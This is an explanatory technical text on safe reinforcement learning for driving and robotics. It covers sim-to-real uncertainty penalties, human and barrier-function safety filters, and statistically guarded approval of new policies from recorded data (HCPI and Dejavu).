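C₁ and C₂ are constants, and ε limits how far reality may lie from the mixture of simulators. Adding simulators does not change C₂ε. The penalty has no separate term for it, so λv must be large enough to cover it too. The result also requires the simulators' predictions to have some minimum spread in every state. If the predictions collapse to a single point, the variance underestimates any mismatch, as acknowledged by As and colleagues.

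For example, suppose the engineers vary the grip of the tyres between 0.7 and 1.0 and overlook ice. Taking the 20-metre bend at 30 km/h requires a grip of about 0.35. Every simulated car has at least twice that, so they all follow the same line round the bend and the predictions agree. This makes v almost zero, so the penalty is almost zero for any reasonable λ, even though a real car on ice with a grip of 0.1 would slide off the road.

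The theorem still holds here, but its guarantee is worthless because the simulators give the slide practically no probability, which makes ε enormous. Tangri and Calliess note that SPiDR's guarantees hold with respect to the assumed uncertainty set. RAMU has the same limitation, since its opponent can only change the probabilities of existing models, not add an icy one. Automatic domain randomization, which widens a setting's range when the policy performs well at its edges, might eventually reach a grip of 0.1 if grip is among the varied settings. But *Physical AI* points out that such adaptation is limited to the parameters the engineers selected.

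However, SPiDR handles omissions better than the ice example suggests. As and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks, each time changing the test environment in a way they had deliberately left out of training. For a running four-legged robot, they varied the strength of some motors during training but kept friction fixed, then lowered the friction coefficient by up to 0.95 in the test. In the racing task, the training simulator did not model the forces between tyre and ground. SPiDR met the limit in all six tasks, while plain domain randomization met it in none.

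The likely reason is that fragile situations are sensitive to many things at once. When As and colleagues mapped v for a pole on a moving cart, it was highest when the pole was nearly upright and the cart pushed hard, where small errors of almost any kind matter. A policy that avoids such states because of uncertainty about motor strength also gains some protection against errors in friction. The icy bend, however, is dangerous because it looks easy in every simulator. Also, the robot's cost was based on joint angles, so its success on a slippery floor is weak evidence about whether it would have slipped.

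SPiDR does not always succeed even in simulation, since it went slightly over its limit in one of Han and Feng's two tasks.

### The hardware trials

As and colleagues then ran frozen policies on two real machines. One was a fast remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. The cost for a policy was the car's kinetic energy during a collision, so a hard crash counted for more than a light one, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. They ran five trials of each policy.

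The other machine was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each step in which any joint entered roughly the outer quarter of its range, because excessive joint motion can make the legs hit each other and cause a fall. Each policy had ten trials, and every policy received the same command sequences.

On both machines, plain domain randomization met the limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on the hardware. SPiDR met it in both settings. As and colleagues got the same result on the Go1 with a different learning algorithm.

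Adding safety did not reduce performance much in these tasks. On the Go1, SPiDR and plain domain randomization lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to reality. On the race car, SPiDR got more reward because the domain randomization policy drove too fast and often overshot the goal.

With RAMU, the Go1 followed commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial. This is a weak test of RAMU's treatment of risk because As and colleagues trained it with its default settings in a single standard simulator. They think the lack of randomization is the main reason the robot fell, and note that the two could be combined. In most simulated tasks RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR, and it did clearly worse only on the race car.

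A simpler form of pessimism is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. On the race car, As and colleagues tried training limits of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the real cost, but neither brought it within the real limit. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that complied even in simulation. A stricter limit also applies the same pessimism everywhere, while SPiDR is most pessimistic where the simulators' predictions differ.

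These trials tested only part of the sim-to-real gap. A motion-capture system tracked the race car, the obstacles stood still, and there was no other traffic. The Go1 could measure its joint angles accurately. The main remaining difference between simulation and reality was the physics, which SPiDR randomizes. Five or ten trials are also too few to show that serious failures are rare.

The policy trains only in simulation, but engineers tune λ using measurements from the real machine, which complicates the claim that all learning happens in simulation. As and colleagues recommend estimating the typical size of v in simulation and choosing a range of λ values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. Engineers then start with the largest value on the real machine and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the starting value is large enough, the first run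 is safe and later runs only recover performance. Engineers have to judge whether it is large enough from how accurate they believe their simulator is.

Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR's policies as a starting point for further learning. In tests that moved from one simulator to another, their agent improved to near-optimal performance without breaking its limit.

### A rehearsal between simulation and reality

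An earlier paper, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022), adds an intermediate stage called Lab between the simulator and the real world. Lab is more realistic than the first simulator, and failures there matter more. The approach follows the ordinary engineering practice of testing a car on a track before it goes on the road.

Hsu and colleagues' task was to guide a four-legged robot through furnished rooms using camera images and the distance and direction of the goal. In the first stage, they trained two policies in 500 simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture. One policy heads for the goal, and a backup policy only avoids obstacles. Another network estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes the proposed action and then acts as safely as it can. If the predicted clearance is too small, an override called a shield replaces the proposed action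 with the backup policy's action.

Near misses can improve the estimate because it uses the distance to the nearest obstacle, whereas earlier shields were trained only on whether the robot had collided. In the Lab stage, which used realistic room layouts, the shield was always active, and the robot had 23% fewer safety violations than with earlier methods. In simpler rooms, the reduction ranged from 4% to 77%.

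Lab training also produces a guarantee. Instead of one policy, the method trains a family of policies that take different routes round the furniture, and Lab training changes only how often it picks each of them. The guarantee says that, with probability 1 − δ over the choice of Lab rooms:

success rate in new rooms ≥ success rate in Lab rooms − √[(K + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N)]

N is the number of Lab rooms, and K measures how far Lab training has moved the family from its starting point. Hsu and colleagues set δ to 0.01, so even if K were zero, the deduction would be 19.5 percentage points with 100 rooms and 6.6 points with 1,000. In practice, they used a slightly tighter version of this formula.

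They then ran the robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces at Princeton University:

| Outcome | Guaranteed minimum | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a collision | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| No collision | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |

The robot therefore collided in four of the 30 real trials and reached the goal in 23. In the other three, all in the same room, the shield kept turning it away from a cluttered group of desks until time ran out. The robot reached the goal there with a smaller safety margin. A similar method without a shield succeeded in 13 of 30 trials, and an earlier shielded method in 20.

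The real results were above the guaranteed minimum, but a guarantee of 70.8% still allows nearly three runs in ten to end in a collision. That may be tolerable for a slow indoor robot, but it would not be for a car. The guarantee also assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, so it doesn't cover an unfamiliar kind of building, much as SPiDR's guarantee doesn't cover ice.

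The Lab stage in these experiments was also simulated, because a tight guarantee needs at least a few hundred environments and a university cannot easily build that many. Hsu and colleagues expect that companies with large test facilities or driving fleets could run this stage on real machines. The shield would then have to prevent real collisions while the policy was still learning.

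## Learning on the real vehicle behind a safeguard

Some researchers go further than Hsu and colleagues and train the policy mainly on the real vehicle, as others do with robot arms and legged robots. The best argument for this is that no simulator contains everything. On a real road the physics, the sensor noise and the other road users are accurate by definition, and a car that practises through the winter will meet ice even if nobody thought to simulate it. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Drive in a Day* that nobody can collect expert examples of every situation a car may encounter, so recordings of human drivers don't fill the gap either.

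The vehicle then needs a safeguard, which can be a human or an automatic controller. Safeguarding is easier than driving well because the safeguard only has to notice when an action is about to cause harm and know one way to prevent it, such as braking.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an ideal case, this kind of protection need not reduce performance. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces an action with a safe one only when the action could take the machine to a state from which nothing can guarantee safety. An agent that trains behind such a filter never reaches a catastrophic state. If its learning algorithm converges to the best behaviour available, the policy and filter together earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. But the result only applies if engineers can build such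 a filter and keep it on after training.

### Fifteen minutes on a private road

Kendall and colleagues were the first to demonstrate deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized car. Their two-seat electric Renault Twizy learned to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The network received images from a single camera and the car's speed and steering angle, and chose a steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the car learned to travel as far as possible without a takeover.

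The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients, trains two networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow an action, and the actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. To explore, the algorithm adds random noise to the actor's choices.

When the car left its lane and could not recover, the safety driver took over and steered it back to the centre, while the onboard computer updated the networks. After 11 such episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered less than 200 metres, the car drove the whole road without help. This version first compressed each image into a short code. A version that worked from raw pixels needed 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and the driver still had to take over once in the test. A car that only drove straight ahead needed a takeover every 23 metres, so the task required some steering.

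The result is weak evidence of how the car would handle traffic, because Kendall and colleagues could stop and discard an episode if another driver wanted to use the road. They had also tuned the algorithm in a simulator beforehand. They expected the training signal to weaken as the car improved, because takeovers would become rarer.

### How a takeover becomes a training signal

In that experiment a takeover only ended the episode, and the algorithm learned nothing from how the driver corrected the car. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents H-DSAC, which also learns from the correction and uses no reward for speed, progress or avoiding collisions.

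Suppose the car is heading for a cyclist. The policy steers straight on, and the driver takes over and steers left. The system stores the state with both actions. It then trains the critic to give the driver's action a value of +1 and the policy's action −1. The policy learns to choose actions with higher values, so it becomes more likely to steer left in similar situations.

At most steps nobody intervenes, so there is no label. The critic then learns from what happened next. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, its target is:

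value of this action = γ × value of the policy's next action

If γ is 0.9 and the next action has a value of −1, this action gets −0.9 and the one before it gets −0.81. The policy therefore also learns to avoid the actions that led to the takeover. Once it has adopted the driver's correction, the next action is worth +1 and the earlier values rise again. The critic predicts a distribution for each value instead of a single number, hence "Distributional" in the method's full name, Human-Guided Distributional Soft Actor-Critic.

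This makes the driver's judgement the standard of good driving. If the driver lets the car pass cyclists too closely, nothing in the training signal discourages it.

Li and colleagues first tested H-DSAC in the MetaDrive simulator, where a person watched a screen and could take over with a steering wheel. They trained H-DSAC on 20 road layouts and tested it on 10 others.

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Test runs completed | Collisions per test run |
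|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no human | 1,000,000 | 45,120 | 44% | 3.92 |
| SAC, no human | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 73% | 1.00 |
| DSAC, no human | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 77% | 0.47 |
| HG-DAgger, imitates corrections | 50,000 | 56 | 30% | 2.10 |
| IWR, imitates corrections | 50,000 | 49 | 70% | 4.00 |
| PVP, labels without distributions | 50,000 | 34 | 80% | 0.65 |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 32 | 83% | 0.31 |

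DSAC had about 230 times as many training collisions as H-DSAC, partly because it trained for 20 times as long. Per step, it had about 12 times as many. The person supplied 14,800 of H-DSAC's 50,000 training steps, or 30%. H-DSAC's lead over PVP in completed runs is within the variation between repeats.

The 32 collisions are more troubling because a person was supervising throughout. When a person did all the driving for 50,000 steps, there were still 23 collisions, so these roads were evidently hard to drive from a screen. Either number would be unacceptable on a real street.

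In the real-world test, an unmanned ground vehicle trained on campus roads at Tianjin University for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or about 2.8 hours. For the first 10,000 steps, nearly 17 minutes, its behaviour was close to random and the operator took over frequently. Takeovers became rarer up to 40,000 steps as the vehicle learned to drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. They rose sharply at around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle faced more complex scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and fell again by 60,000. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route without help.

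It then drove a second route it had not trained on, passing a stationary vehicle and getting through a busy junction. Li and colleagues give examples of these drives but no success rate, so they show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

A policy that can already drive need not start with random behaviour, but its driving may still get worse before it improves. *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (Lemmel, Resch and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on recordings of human driving, then let them continue learning on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a line on the floor. An operator steered the car back when it strayed. Most policies earned less reward at first, probably because the critic started from random values, but later earned more than they had at the start.

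Recovery was weaker when Lemmel and colleagues shifted the steering by 0.1 radians during a run. In one case the reward per lap fell from 1,901 to −4,854, and the best later lap reached only −1,708. They describe the recovered levels as comparable to the initial ones, but the best lap after the shift had a negative reward in all three runs they report.

### How much time the driver has

A human safeguard works only if the driver has time to react. If a car one metre from the edge of its lane begins to drift out at an angle of five degrees, it reaches the edge in about four seconds at 10 km/h and about 0.8 seconds at 50 km/h. In that time the driver has to notice the drift, decide that the policy will not correct it, and turn the wheel.

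Kendall and colleagues kept to the easy end of this range by ending any episode in which the car exceeded 10 km/h. They also had to tune the exploration noise, because the driver can more easily anticipate small disturbances that quickly die away, but the agent learns more about what its actions can do from larger ones. Faster driving would therefore require less exploration or a safeguard that reacts faster than a person.

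The safety driver can also become distracted, as the operator did in the 2018 Uber crash. Staying attentive gets harder as the policy improves, because the driver has to watch for longer without doing anything.

### A filter that brakes in time

An automatic filter can check every action before the vehicle carries it out. One common design uses a control barrier function, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) apply to cruise control and lane keeping in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. This function, h, turns the vehicle's state into a number that is negative if the state is unsafe.

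Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed and b its hardest possible braking. A suitable barrier function is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v² / (2b)

At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with b at 5 m/s², the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, h is 30 metres.

The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

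rate of change of h ≥ −κh

With κ at 0.5 per second, a margin of 30 metres may shrink by up to 15 metres per second, and a margin of 12 metres by up to 6. A margin of zero may not shrink, so h never becomes negative. Earlier versions of the method did not allow h to fall at all, so in this example they would make the car brake as hard as possible however far away the obstacle was.

If the car accelerates at rate a, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b). Putting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

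a ≤ b(κh/v − 1)

For the car travelling at 10 metres per second:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 22 m | 12 m | −2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of +1 m/s². The filter allows this at 40 metres, but at 22 metres it brakes at 2 m/s² instead, because it chooses the allowed action closest to the proposed one, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The policy can still explore any action that leaves enough room to stop.

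Researchers also call such overrides shields. Oh and colleagues use the word only for safeguards that work on a simplified model with finitely many states, but Hsu and colleagues used it for a learned override.

### Learning behind a predictive filter

In October 2026, the Tianjin group replaced the human safeguard with an automatic one in SOAR-Flow (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Safe Execution*). The system combines barrier functions with model predictive control. Like CARL, it replans at every step, but it uses a vehicle model that engineers supply instead of learned models.

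The policy proposes a nearby point to drive towards. The filter predicts the path that the vehicle would take and accepts the point if every predicted step satisfies:

h at the next step ≥ ρ × h at this step

Here ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. At ten steps a second, ρ = 0.95 would correspond to κ = 0.5 in the braking example. The path must also end in a state where a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. If the proposed point fails the check, the filter searches for another, such as one that leads round the obstacle.

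SOAR-Flow credits the resulting reward to the action the vehicle carried out, which may differ from the one the policy proposed. It also trains the policy to imitate the filter's corrections. Another network predicts how much correction an action will lead to, which encourages the policy to slow down or move over early. Both influences fade as the predicted need for correction falls, so that the policy can find better solutions than the filter's.

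For the test on a real unmanned ground vehicle, a human driver recorded 24 demonstrations of passing an obstacle, 12 on each side. A policy trained to imitate these then practised on two new layouts with the filter active. In the first, an obstruction blocked one side of the obstacle. The second required a figure-of-eight path round two obstacles.

On the layout with the closed side, the filter corrected 4.31% of the imitation policy's actions, 2.46% of those from a comparison method called Gaussian-DSAC, and 0.68% of SOAR-Flow's. At ten decisions a second, that is one correction every 2.3 seconds for the imitation policy and one every 15 seconds for SOAR-Flow.

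Each method had 20 trials on a right-angled bend with two obstacles, a layout not used in training. The learned policies drove without the filter, although a controller still tracked the chosen path. SOAR-Flow succeeded in 19 trials, Gaussian-DSAC in 18 and the imitation policy in 11. A non-learning controller that used barrier functions and predictive control succeeded in 17. With so few trials, the difference between 19 and 17 could easily be chance.

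### When the model or the sensors are wrong

In the held-out test, the fixed controller got past the first obstacle but hit the second. It used the same kind of calculation as the filter, so such calculations evidently do not rule out collisions in practice.

Li and colleagues state the conditions under which their filter works. The planner must always find a feasible path, and the real vehicle must follow the prediction closely. If h can fall below its allowed value by at most ε at each step, then after t steps:

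h ≥ ρᵗh₀ − ε(1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ)

where h₀ is the starting margin. Suppose ρ is 0.95 and ε is five centimetres. The last term grows towards 0.05/0.05, or one metre, so small errors at each step can eventually put the vehicle up to a metre over the boundary. The guarantee also applies only at the moments when the controller takes a reading, not between them.

Errors in the braking model are especially dangerous. Suppose an obstacle appears 10 metres ahead of the car in the braking example. The filter calculates that h is zero, so full braking will just stop the car in time. But if the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

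Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem with a heavy truck in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*. Their first controller used a simplified model of the braking system and kept the truck safe in simulation, but in the experiment, unmodelled braking behaviour led to a safety violation and a collision. They measured the disturbance and added a margin for it, after which the truck braked early and hard enough to keep its distance. The method can therefore cope with an imperfect model if engineers know roughly how wrong it is, which is much the same knowledge that they need for simulator training.

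The filter also depends on perception. If the sensors place an obstacle two metres too far away, the true margin is two metres smaller than the filter calculates. If they miss a pedestrian, she does not appear in h, and the filter will not block an action that hits her.

Even with good sensors, a perfect filter is hard to compute. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method becomes impractical beyond six continuous variables, so they trained networks to approximate it for a simulated car. A filter that relied on its network's estimate of safety reduced violations but still allowed some. Another filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop. It had no violations in two tasks with five training runs each. But it checked each manoeuvre in the same simulator the car was driving in, and no simulator reproduces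 a real street exactly.

How the policy learns also affects how often a filter fails. In Li and colleagues' simulations, SOAR-Flow accumulated an average safety cost of 0.18 while training behind the filter, compared with 18.2 for a variant that learned only from its estimates of task reward. In later tests, the filter corrected 0.72% of SOAR-Flow's actions and 37% of the variant's. An imperfect filter probably lets more unsafe actions through when it has to intervene so often.

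### Relying on being corrected

A policy that learns behind a safety filter may never learn to act safely without it. When the policy proposes a dangerous action, the filter substitutes a safe one, and the policy receives whatever reward follows.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured this effect with a simulated drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*. The drone had to fly a figure of eight within set limits, for a maximum score of 250. During training, they subtracted a penalty from the reward proportional to the square of each of the filter's corrections. With a weak penalty, the policy scored 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it.

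A penalty 100 times stronger removed the drop, and the average score was 210.7 with or without the filter. But without it, scores varied much more and the drone still broke its limits, so the policies needed the filter to fly safely.

Training without the filter also has drawbacks. In tests by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a policy trained this way broke the limits in 83% of training steps, compared with 0.2% for training with the filter. Its score fell from 222 to 200 when they added the filter after training. Such a policy can repeatedly move toward a limit while the filter keeps stopping it, which makes the motion jerky.

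They conclude that the filter should stay on. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *CBF-RL*. They train the policy with a filter and an added safety reward, aiming to make it safe enough to run without a filter, and they tested the method on a humanoid robot. SOAR-Flow succeeded 19 times out of 20 without its filter, which suggests that a policy can learn a good deal of caution. But one failure in 20 is far too many for a car, and Oh and colleagues' guarantee applies only when the policy and the filter run together.

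A policy that relies on the filter can still be dangerous even if the filter stays on. If the sensors miss an obstacle, the filter won't intervene, and a policy that has always relied on the filter to avoid obstacles may not react either.

### Trial and error in a reconstructed scene

With either kind of safeguard, an unfinished policy still explores on the road. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TakeVLA, which reconstructs the scene of each takeover and lets the policy explore there instead. So far TakeVLA has run only in the CARLA simulator, where the expert who takes over is a rule-based program with complete information about the scene.

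The policy is a vision-language-action model. It receives a camera image and an instruction, writes a short description of what to do, and then outputs a path and a speed. The expert takes over in three situations:

- The model fails to slow down within half a second when the expert would.
- A collision is less than a second away at the current speeds.
- The car is stuck in dense traffic because it has missed its chances to change lane.

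The expert then drives for 2.5 seconds. The system records this and the second before the takeover, and labels the recording with, for example, an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The model first learns to imitate these examples. The labels from before the takeover teach it to recognise the danger earlier.

Next comes trial and error, in which the system rebuilds two seconds of the scene and the model tries eight different responses. Each response loses reward for its distance from the expert's path, and loses 30 points for every step in which the car overlaps another vehicle. Training makes responses that score above the average of the eight more likely.

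After three rounds of collecting takeovers and training, the driving score on 220 test routes rose from 84.8 to 89.7, and the share of routes completed without a violation rose from 65% to 74%. Most of the improvement came from imitation. In the first round, imitation raised the score from 84.79 to 87.25, and trial and error then added only 0.54 points.

The reconstruction also has some of the simulator's weaknesses. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so if the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, a vehicle behind will drive into it. Two seconds is too short to show whether a manoeuvre that avoids one collision leads to another. On a real road, the reconstruction would also contain any errors in the car's sensor data.

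## Testing each new policy on recorded data before it acts

A policy trained in a simulator, behind a safeguard or in a reconstructed scene still needs approval before it drives on its own. The fourth approach bases that decision on data the operator already has. While an accepted baseline policy drives, its cars record what they observe and do, and what happens next. The cars would have made those trips anyway, so the recordings add no risk. Engineers can use them to train a new policy and to judge it before it controls a car.

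Testing a policy on recorded data has an advantage over the other approaches, which all put an untested policy in control at some point, whether it is still adapting, making its first run after simulation or exploring behind a safeguard. The test takes place before the policy controls anything, and it uses data from real streets.

### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without any new driving. Each recorded step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the estimated value of an action depends partly on the value of the next action. That next action is the one the new policy would choose, and the recordings may contain no example of it.

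The network outputs values even for actions that aren't in the recordings, and training favours actions with high values. Suppose that keeping a safe distance is worth 50, and that the network has learned this from thousands of examples. Ten other manoeuvres, none of them in the recordings, are each worth 40, but the network's estimates for them range from 20 to 60. The policy chooses the one rated 60. An agent that could drive would try the manoeuvre and correct the estimate, but one with only recordings can't, so the error remains and further updates spread it to the actions that lead up to the manoeuvre.

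Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counter this by making the estimates pessimistic. Q(s, a) is the usual symbol for the estimated value of action a in state s. At each recorded state, their method adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

penalty = log(sum of e^Q(s, a) over all actions) − Q(s, recorded action)

The logarithm is close to the highest value in the sum, so the penalty in the example is about 60 − 50 = 10, and training can reduce it by lowering the 60. Once the recorded action's value is a few points above the others, the penalty almost disappears. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial by Levine and colleagues, explains that the ordinary training error anchors the values of recorded actions, so the penalty mostly lowers the others. With a suitable weight on the penalty, the estimated value averaged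 over the policy's actions is no higher than the true average, though the estimate for an individual action can still be too high.

*From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compares this conservative method with plain imitation on about 200,000 nine-second recordings of real traffic from the robotaxi company Waymo. Both methods used the same kind of network. A policy that only imitates people doesn't learn to recover from its own small errors, so it can drift into situations missing from the recordings. In 1,000 new simulated scenes, the best imitation policy collided in 31.1% and succeeded in 17.3%. The conservative policy collided in 4.1% and succeeded in 54.4%.

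The imitation policy was evidently weak, and Guillen-Perez reports no results for offline learning without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the penalty itself. A collision in about one scene in 24 is also far too many for real streets. A policy learned from safe driving can still be unsafe, so it needs to be tested.

### Reweighting the baseline's decisions

Engineers have recordings of what happened when the baseline policy drove, but they want to know what would happen under the candidate policy, its proposed replacement. To estimate this, importance weighting gives each recorded decision more weight the more often the candidate would make it compared with the baseline.

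Take a car at a junction that can either proceed or wait. The baseline proceeds with probability 0.4 and the candidate with probability 0.8. Write P for the average cost after proceeding and W for the average cost after waiting. The candidate's expected cost is:

0.8P + 0.2W = 0.4 × (0.8/0.4) × P + 0.6 × (0.2/0.6) × W

The right-hand side is an average over the baseline's decisions, with a weight of 2 on each decision to proceed and 1/3 on each decision to wait.

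Suppose the recordings contain 40 decisions to proceed and 60 to wait, and four of the 40 led to hard braking, which carries a penalty of 1 each time. The baseline's average penalty is 4/100 = 0.04. The candidate would proceed twice as often, so it should brake hard twice as often. Counting each hard-braking case twice gives an estimated average penalty of (4 × 2)/100 = 0.08 for the candidate, without letting it drive.

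The weights multiply over several steps because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Ten decisions in a row to proceed have a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The candidate would make such a sequence in about 11% of runs, but the baseline does so in only about one run in 9,500. A record of 1,000 runs will probably contain none, so the estimate leaves out more than a tenth of what the candidate would do. If the record does contain one, that run counts as much as 1,024 ordinary runs. The estimate is right on average over many such records but can be badly wrong for any single one.

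When a car makes ten decisions a second, candidate policies have to stay close to the baseline, so the policy can improve only in small steps.

Recordings can't be used to judge an action that the baseline never takes. They contain no outcome for that action, and calculating its weight would require division by zero, so the estimate leaves it out. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) note in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that such gaps make a candidate's estimated performance too low, which errs on the safe side. In an estimate of cost, the same gap is dangerous because it makes the candidate look safer than it is.

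Many hand-written controllers always take the same action in the same situation. Data recorded from such a baseline gives no basis for judging a policy that acts differently. The baseline therefore has to vary its actions at random with known probabilities, and on a street this variation must be harmless.

### Approving only proven improvements

An estimate of a policy's performance can be too high by chance, so a test needs a margin for error. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on the performance of a policy that has never run. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) lets a candidate policy act only if this bound is at least a chosen minimum, such as the baseline policy's performance.

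HCPI uses one fifth of the recorded runs to search for a candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it. It keeps the two sets separate because a search through many policies will find some that look good on the search data by luck. If engineers tested just two policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong pass could be as high as 10%.

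Thomas and colleagues tested HCPI on mountain car, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The strictest version of the test approved improvements with 900 recorded runs, or 400 with a better search for candidate policies. A version that estimates the bound by resampling the data needed as few as 50, but it cannot guarantee the chosen error rate. In practice, all versions wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the 5% limit.

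Repeated testing also increases the risk of approving a bad policy. If each test has a chance δ of doing so, the chance of at least one such approval in k tests is at most kδ. Thomas (2017) gave this bound in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, correcting the 2015 paper's bound of 2δ. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 tests, so a company that tested a new policy every month would have no guarantee left within two years.

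### How Dejavu tests a candidate

In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess presented Dejavu, which provides a single guarantee that covers an unlimited series of updates. Dejavu trains each candidate in a simulator, starting from the baseline and penalising large departures from its behaviour. It then freezes the candidate and tests it on the baseline's recorded runs in the target environment. Unlike HCPI, it can use all these runs for testing, because it uses none of them for training. Other methods, including SPiDR, could also supply the candidates.

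For each recorded run, Dejavu calculates a weighted cost:

X = sum over all steps t of γᵗ × min(ρₜ, ρ_max) × cₜ

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, γ is the discount factor, and ρₜ is the product of the weights up to that step. ρₜ excludes later decisions because they can't change a cost that has already occurred. The clip ρ_max caps ρₜ to stop a few runs from dominating the estimate. Tangri and Calliess set ρ_max to about 2.72, so a cost that follows ten decisions to proceed is multiplied by 2.72 instead of 1,024.

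The clip applies to the product of the weights rather than to each weight separately, so weights above and below 1 can cancel out first. If engineers capped every weight at 1, the candidate in the junction example would get a cost of 0.04, the same as the baseline, and the test would miss the extra cost it is meant to find.

The average of X estimates the candidate's cost, and Dejavu then needs an upper bound that allows for luck. The calculation works like a series of bets. Rescale the costs so that the highest possible X is 1, and let m be the cost limit on this scale. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each run that X will be below m. Each run multiplies the capital by:

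1 + λ(m − X)

The gambler must choose λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the run. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, these bets do not make money on average, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.0375, the capital must reach 26.7.

Suppose m is 0.5 and λ is 1. A run with no cost multiplies the capital by 1.5, and a run with the highest possible cost halves it. Nine runs in a row without cost bring the capital to about 38, which is enough to conclude that the candidate is within the limit.

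This result holds however often engineers check the data, so with Dejavu they can add runs in batches and stop as soon as the candidate passes. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a single check at a sample size chosen in advance. Checking it after every batch and stopping at the first pass raises the error rate, because each check is another chance for the candidate to pass by luck.

The upper bound U is the highest average cost that the bets have not yet ruled out. Dejavu promotes the candidate to be the new baseline if:

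U + h ≤ d

where d is the cost limit and h is the most that costs after the end of the recorded run could add. Otherwise Dejavu collects more runs of the baseline. It refuses the candidate when the data budget for the test runs out, or earlier if the candidate is unlikely to pass in time.

This calculation does not use the simulator, so a poor simulator does not make Dejavu more likely to approve an unsafe policy. It does produce candidate policies that fail or need more data.

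### One error budget for every update

Tangri and Calliess fix the chance of error for the whole series in advance and divide it among the tests. The simplest schedule gives test number n a share of 1/(n(n + 1)), which is a half for the first test, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. Each share equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so the shares never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are. If the total chance of error is set at 0.075, the first three tests get 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625.

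Later tests are harder to pass under this schedule. The tenth test has an allowance of 0.00068, so the gambler's capital must reach about 1,470 instead of 27. Although this target is about 55 times higher, reaching it takes only about 2.2 times as many runs because the capital grows by multiplication.

Dejavu saves data and allowances by reusing them. When a candidate fails, the baseline stays the same, so Dejavu tests the next candidate on the existing recordings before it collects more. When a candidate passes, the next test reuses its allowance. This does not increase the total risk. If the promoted candidate was safe, the test made no unsafe promotion, so its allowance is still available. If the candidate was unsafe, the series has already failed, and further errors don't matter to the guarantee because it covers only the chance that the series ever fails.

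Dejavu also reserves part of each new share for further attempts in case a candidate fails, and it reserves less when candidates usually pass. In a series where every candidate passes, the allowances grow:

| Test | Simplest schedule | Dejavu, if all earlier candidates passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0375 | 0.0188 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0271 |
| 3 | 0.00625 | 0.0318 |
| 4 | 0.00375 | 0.0348 |
| 10 | 0.00068 | 0.0419 |

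The guarantee holds only if engineers do not use the current baseline's recordings, or the results of tests on them, to design the next candidate. If a candidate fails because it brakes too late, they will want to correct its braking, but doing so would break this condition until a new baseline is in place and has fresh recordings.

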